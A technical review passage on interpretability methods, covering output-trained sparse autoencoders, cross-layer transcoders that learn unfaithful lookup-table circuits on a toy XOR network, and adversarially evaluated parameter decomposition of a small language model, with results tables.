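| Training target | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Original outputs | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Original outputs and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Autoencoders trained on outputs achieved the same loss as ordinary ones with fewer than half as many active features, but the activations in later layers were much further from the original model's. Two autoencoders trained on outputs with different random seeds also learned quite different features, whereas ordinary autoencoders learned similar ones. Braun and colleagues conclude that many sets of features can produce the same output distribution by different paths through the network.

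They had expected this risk, and their remedy, shown in the last row of the table, adds a penalty for departing from the original activations in later layers. With this penalty, the later activations were about as close to the original ones as with ordinary training, and the features were consistent across seeds. However, the penalty may lead the autoencoder to learn features that matter less to the output.

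### A two-step computation rewritten as one step

A transcoder also uses a sparse set of features, but it predicts a layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing an activation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses transcoders for MLP layers. Researchers can therefore run a transcoder in place of the layer and trace how features in one layer affect features in the next.

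A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of a single MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder can read at one layer and write to that layer and every later one. Researchers introduced cross-layer transcoders because several layers often strengthen the same feature in turn, and representing that feature once makes the circuit smaller.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, tests whether such a model computes its answers in the same steps as the original. A longer forum post on the same work, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, describes a network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) from four inputs, each +1 or −1, in two steps:

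1. The first layer computes e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1) and h = ReLU(d − c − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1. If they are equal, both are 0. The same goes for g and h.
2. The second layer computes i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

Both kinds of transcoder, trained on all 16 possible inputs, reconstructed the layers' outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder learned the second step. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder replaced the two-step calculation with a lookup table. It used no second-layer features and eight first-layer features, four of which each recognised one of the four inputs with a true answer and wrote that answer directly to the output.

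On these inputs the loss gap and the KL divergence are both zero, and so is the difference on the worst single input. An intervention does distinguish the original network from the lookup table. If the researchers block the second layer from reading e, f, g and h, the original network can no longer compute the answer, but the lookup table would still give the right answer because it doesn't depend on those values.

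The researchers trace the rewrite to the sparsity penalty, which grows with the length of all of a feature's output vectors joined together. Once a first-layer feature is active, writing to further layers adds little to its penalty. A feature that writes with strength 1 to each of nine layers has a penalty of 3 (the square root of 9), while nine separate features of strength 1 would have a total penalty of 9. Skipping the intermediate steps therefore lowers the penalty whenever the outputs still match.

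A commenter suggested testing the toy model on inputs other than +1 and −1, where the lookup table might give different answers. The commenter cared about unfaithful circuits only if they led to wrong predictions on new kinds of input. One researcher liked the idea but replied that agreement on new data wouldn't establish faithfulness, because different procedures can still give the same outputs, as quicksort and mergesort do.

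The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, the two kinds of transcoder gave different accounts of how the model completes a phrase in the MIT software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer account included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which also worked on a licence the researchers had made up. Suppressing them made the model predict "selling". The cross-layer account had no such features and suggested pure memorisation. The researchers concede that they don't know the true computation, so the cross-layer account could be correct.

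### Splitting the weights themselves

Transcoders and autoencoders are new functions fitted to the network's activations, so they can compute the answer differently from the network. Parameter decomposition instead divides the network's weights into parts that add up to the original weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, develops an adversarial version of this method and applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

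The method trains two things together, the parts and a second network that predicts which of them matter on each input:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix responds to a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output. Whatever the sum misses goes into a leftover matrix, which the method always treats as unimportant.
2. For each token in a text, the second network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every part.
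3. The method multiplies each part by g + (1 − g) · r, where r is between 0 and 1. A part with g = 1 always stays whole, while a part with g = 0 can keep any fraction of its size.
4. It runs the model with these weakened parts and measures the KL divergence from the original output. It does this once with random values of r, and once with values that an adversary has chosen by gradient ascent to make the divergence as large as possible.
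5. Training lowers both divergences while penalising high importance, so that the second network marks as few parts as possible as important. A further penalty discourages parts that matter on many inputs, because such a part may be doing several unrelated jobs.

An earlier version used only random ablation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tested it on toy models, where it recovered the known mechanisms. But on language models, Bushnaq and colleagues found that random ablation was not enough, because an adversary could still find ablations that did much more damage than random ones.

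The 2026 decomposition ended with about 10,000 parts in use, and an average of 205 had nonzero importance for each token. The table gives the loss with different parts removed. The leftover matrices are removed in every case.

| Version of the model | Cross-entropy (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random ablation of unimportant parts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
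| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

An increase of 0.01 nats is equivalent to losing 18% of the pretraining compute, so a decomposition that looks nearly perfect in nats may still omit much of what the model learned late in training. The second row tests only whether the parts add up to the original weights. The fourth row directly tests the hypothesis that the other parts don't matter on a given input, and there the loss rises by 0.23 nats.

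Bushnaq and colleagues treat such reconstruction scores as necessary but not sufficient. They note that they could easily have made the scores in the fourth and sixth rows almost perfect by training for them, without capturing any more of the model's computation, so those rows are informative only because the training didn't target them. By the same reasoning, they think it very unlikely that circuits found by training masks would survive adversarial ablation, since those methods train and test on one particular ablation.

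They also compared their method with transcoders trained to minimise KL divergence from the original outputs. When researchers replace all four MLP layers at once, each transcoder can read either the original model's activations or activations altered by earlier transcoders. A faithful replacement should do about equally well with both inputs.

| Replacement | Loss increase in the training condition (nats) | Loss increase in the other condition (nats) |
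|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | as low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | as low as 0.32 | 1.6–2.2 |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The transcoders trained on altered activations had learned to compensate for one another's errors as well as to imitate the layers, so a low average KL divergence in one condition didn't mean that each transcoder computed what its layer computes. The parameter decomposition had a higher loss than the best transcoders had in the condition they were trained in, which Bushnaq and colleagues regard as an expected consequence of faithfulness.

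### Removing every combination of unimportant parts

A simpler test would remove all the unimportant parts together and check whether the output changes. Bushnaq and colleagues reject this test because two parts can cancel each other out, as two of the components did in the sum of three sines, and they count both such parts as important.

The simpler test can fail even more badly. Suppose each text x in the dataset has its own invented set of weights θ_x, which happens to give the original model's output on x and is marked important only on x. One more part, always marked unimportant, makes the parts sum to the original weights. Removing all the unimportant parts then reproduces the original output exactly on every text, so the KL divergence is zero. But the parts form a lookup table of the dataset and have nothing to do with how the network works. The decomposition fails when a part meant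 for another text is left in, because the extra weights interfere with the output.

Requiring that every combination be removable also allows researchers to combine explanations. Suppose the parts in S₁ explain the output on text x₁ and the parts in S₂ explain it on x₂. Writing f(x; S) for the model's output on x with only the parts in S, the requirement implies

f(x₁; S₁) ≈ f(x₁; S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂; S₂) ≈ f(x₂; S₁ ∪ S₂)

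A single larger set of parts then accounts for both texts. Researchers could in principle build up from explanations of single inputs to an explanation of the whole model by adding more texts.

Nobody can test every combination, so the adversary searches for a bad one. Bushnaq and colleagues evaluated the finished decomposition on 128 texts of 512 tokens, using one r per part, shared across the whole batch. More optimisation steps make the attack stronger.

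| Adversary's optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model with no information, guessing uniformly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary, would be at most 10.8 nats from the original. Beyond 160 steps, therefore, the ablated model does much worse than uniform guessing, because it gives almost no probability to tokens that the original favours. The adversary caused this by weakening only parts that the decomposition marks as unimportant.

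This failure was barely visible in the same decomposition's average scores. Random ablation raised the loss by 0.13 nats, and the average KL divergence was 0.24 nats in a slightly different set-up that ablated a random selection of the matrices. Averaging the KL divergence instead of the loss would not have revealed the failure, but searching for the worst ablation did. KL divergence is still the better target for such a search, because maximizing the loss would miss ablations that change the predictions without making them worse.

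### How much robustness to require

Bushnaq and colleagues think the decomposition could be substantially more robust, but they don't want it to withstand every attack. As with the most damaging swaps in causal scrubbing, an unrestricted adversary can turn harmless noise into a large error. A network can contain more circuits than neurons, and the circuits not in use on an input then each add a little interference to the output. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each add +0.01 or −0.01 at random. Their sum is typically about 1 in either direction, but an adversary that removes all the negative ones leaves a sum of about 50. To be completely robust, the decomposition would have to mark all 10,000 circuits as important, even though the network isn't using them on that input.

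For this reason the evaluation makes the adversary use the same ablation on every text in the batch. An ablation that exploits the noise on one text will rarely work on the others, whereas a real flaw in the decomposition should show up on many texts. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the restriction by how people would use the decomposition. Someone who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the parts that matter on biology texts, and would need the model to behave as before on all other texts. That choice of parts is very unlikely to match the noise on an unrelated text, and if it did, the edited model would misbehave only on that text.

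They concede that the unused circuits are somewhat involved in the output, so a description that leaves them out is only mostly faithful. They accept the omission because it makes the description far shorter and changes its predictions only for very unusual combinations of ablations and inputs. As a practical standard, they suggest that a decomposition is robust enough if the ablations researchers would actually perform are unlikely to break it. They don't know how many adversarial steps correspond to that standard, or whether the present decomposition is robust enough for explanations of single texts to combine into an explanation of the whole model.
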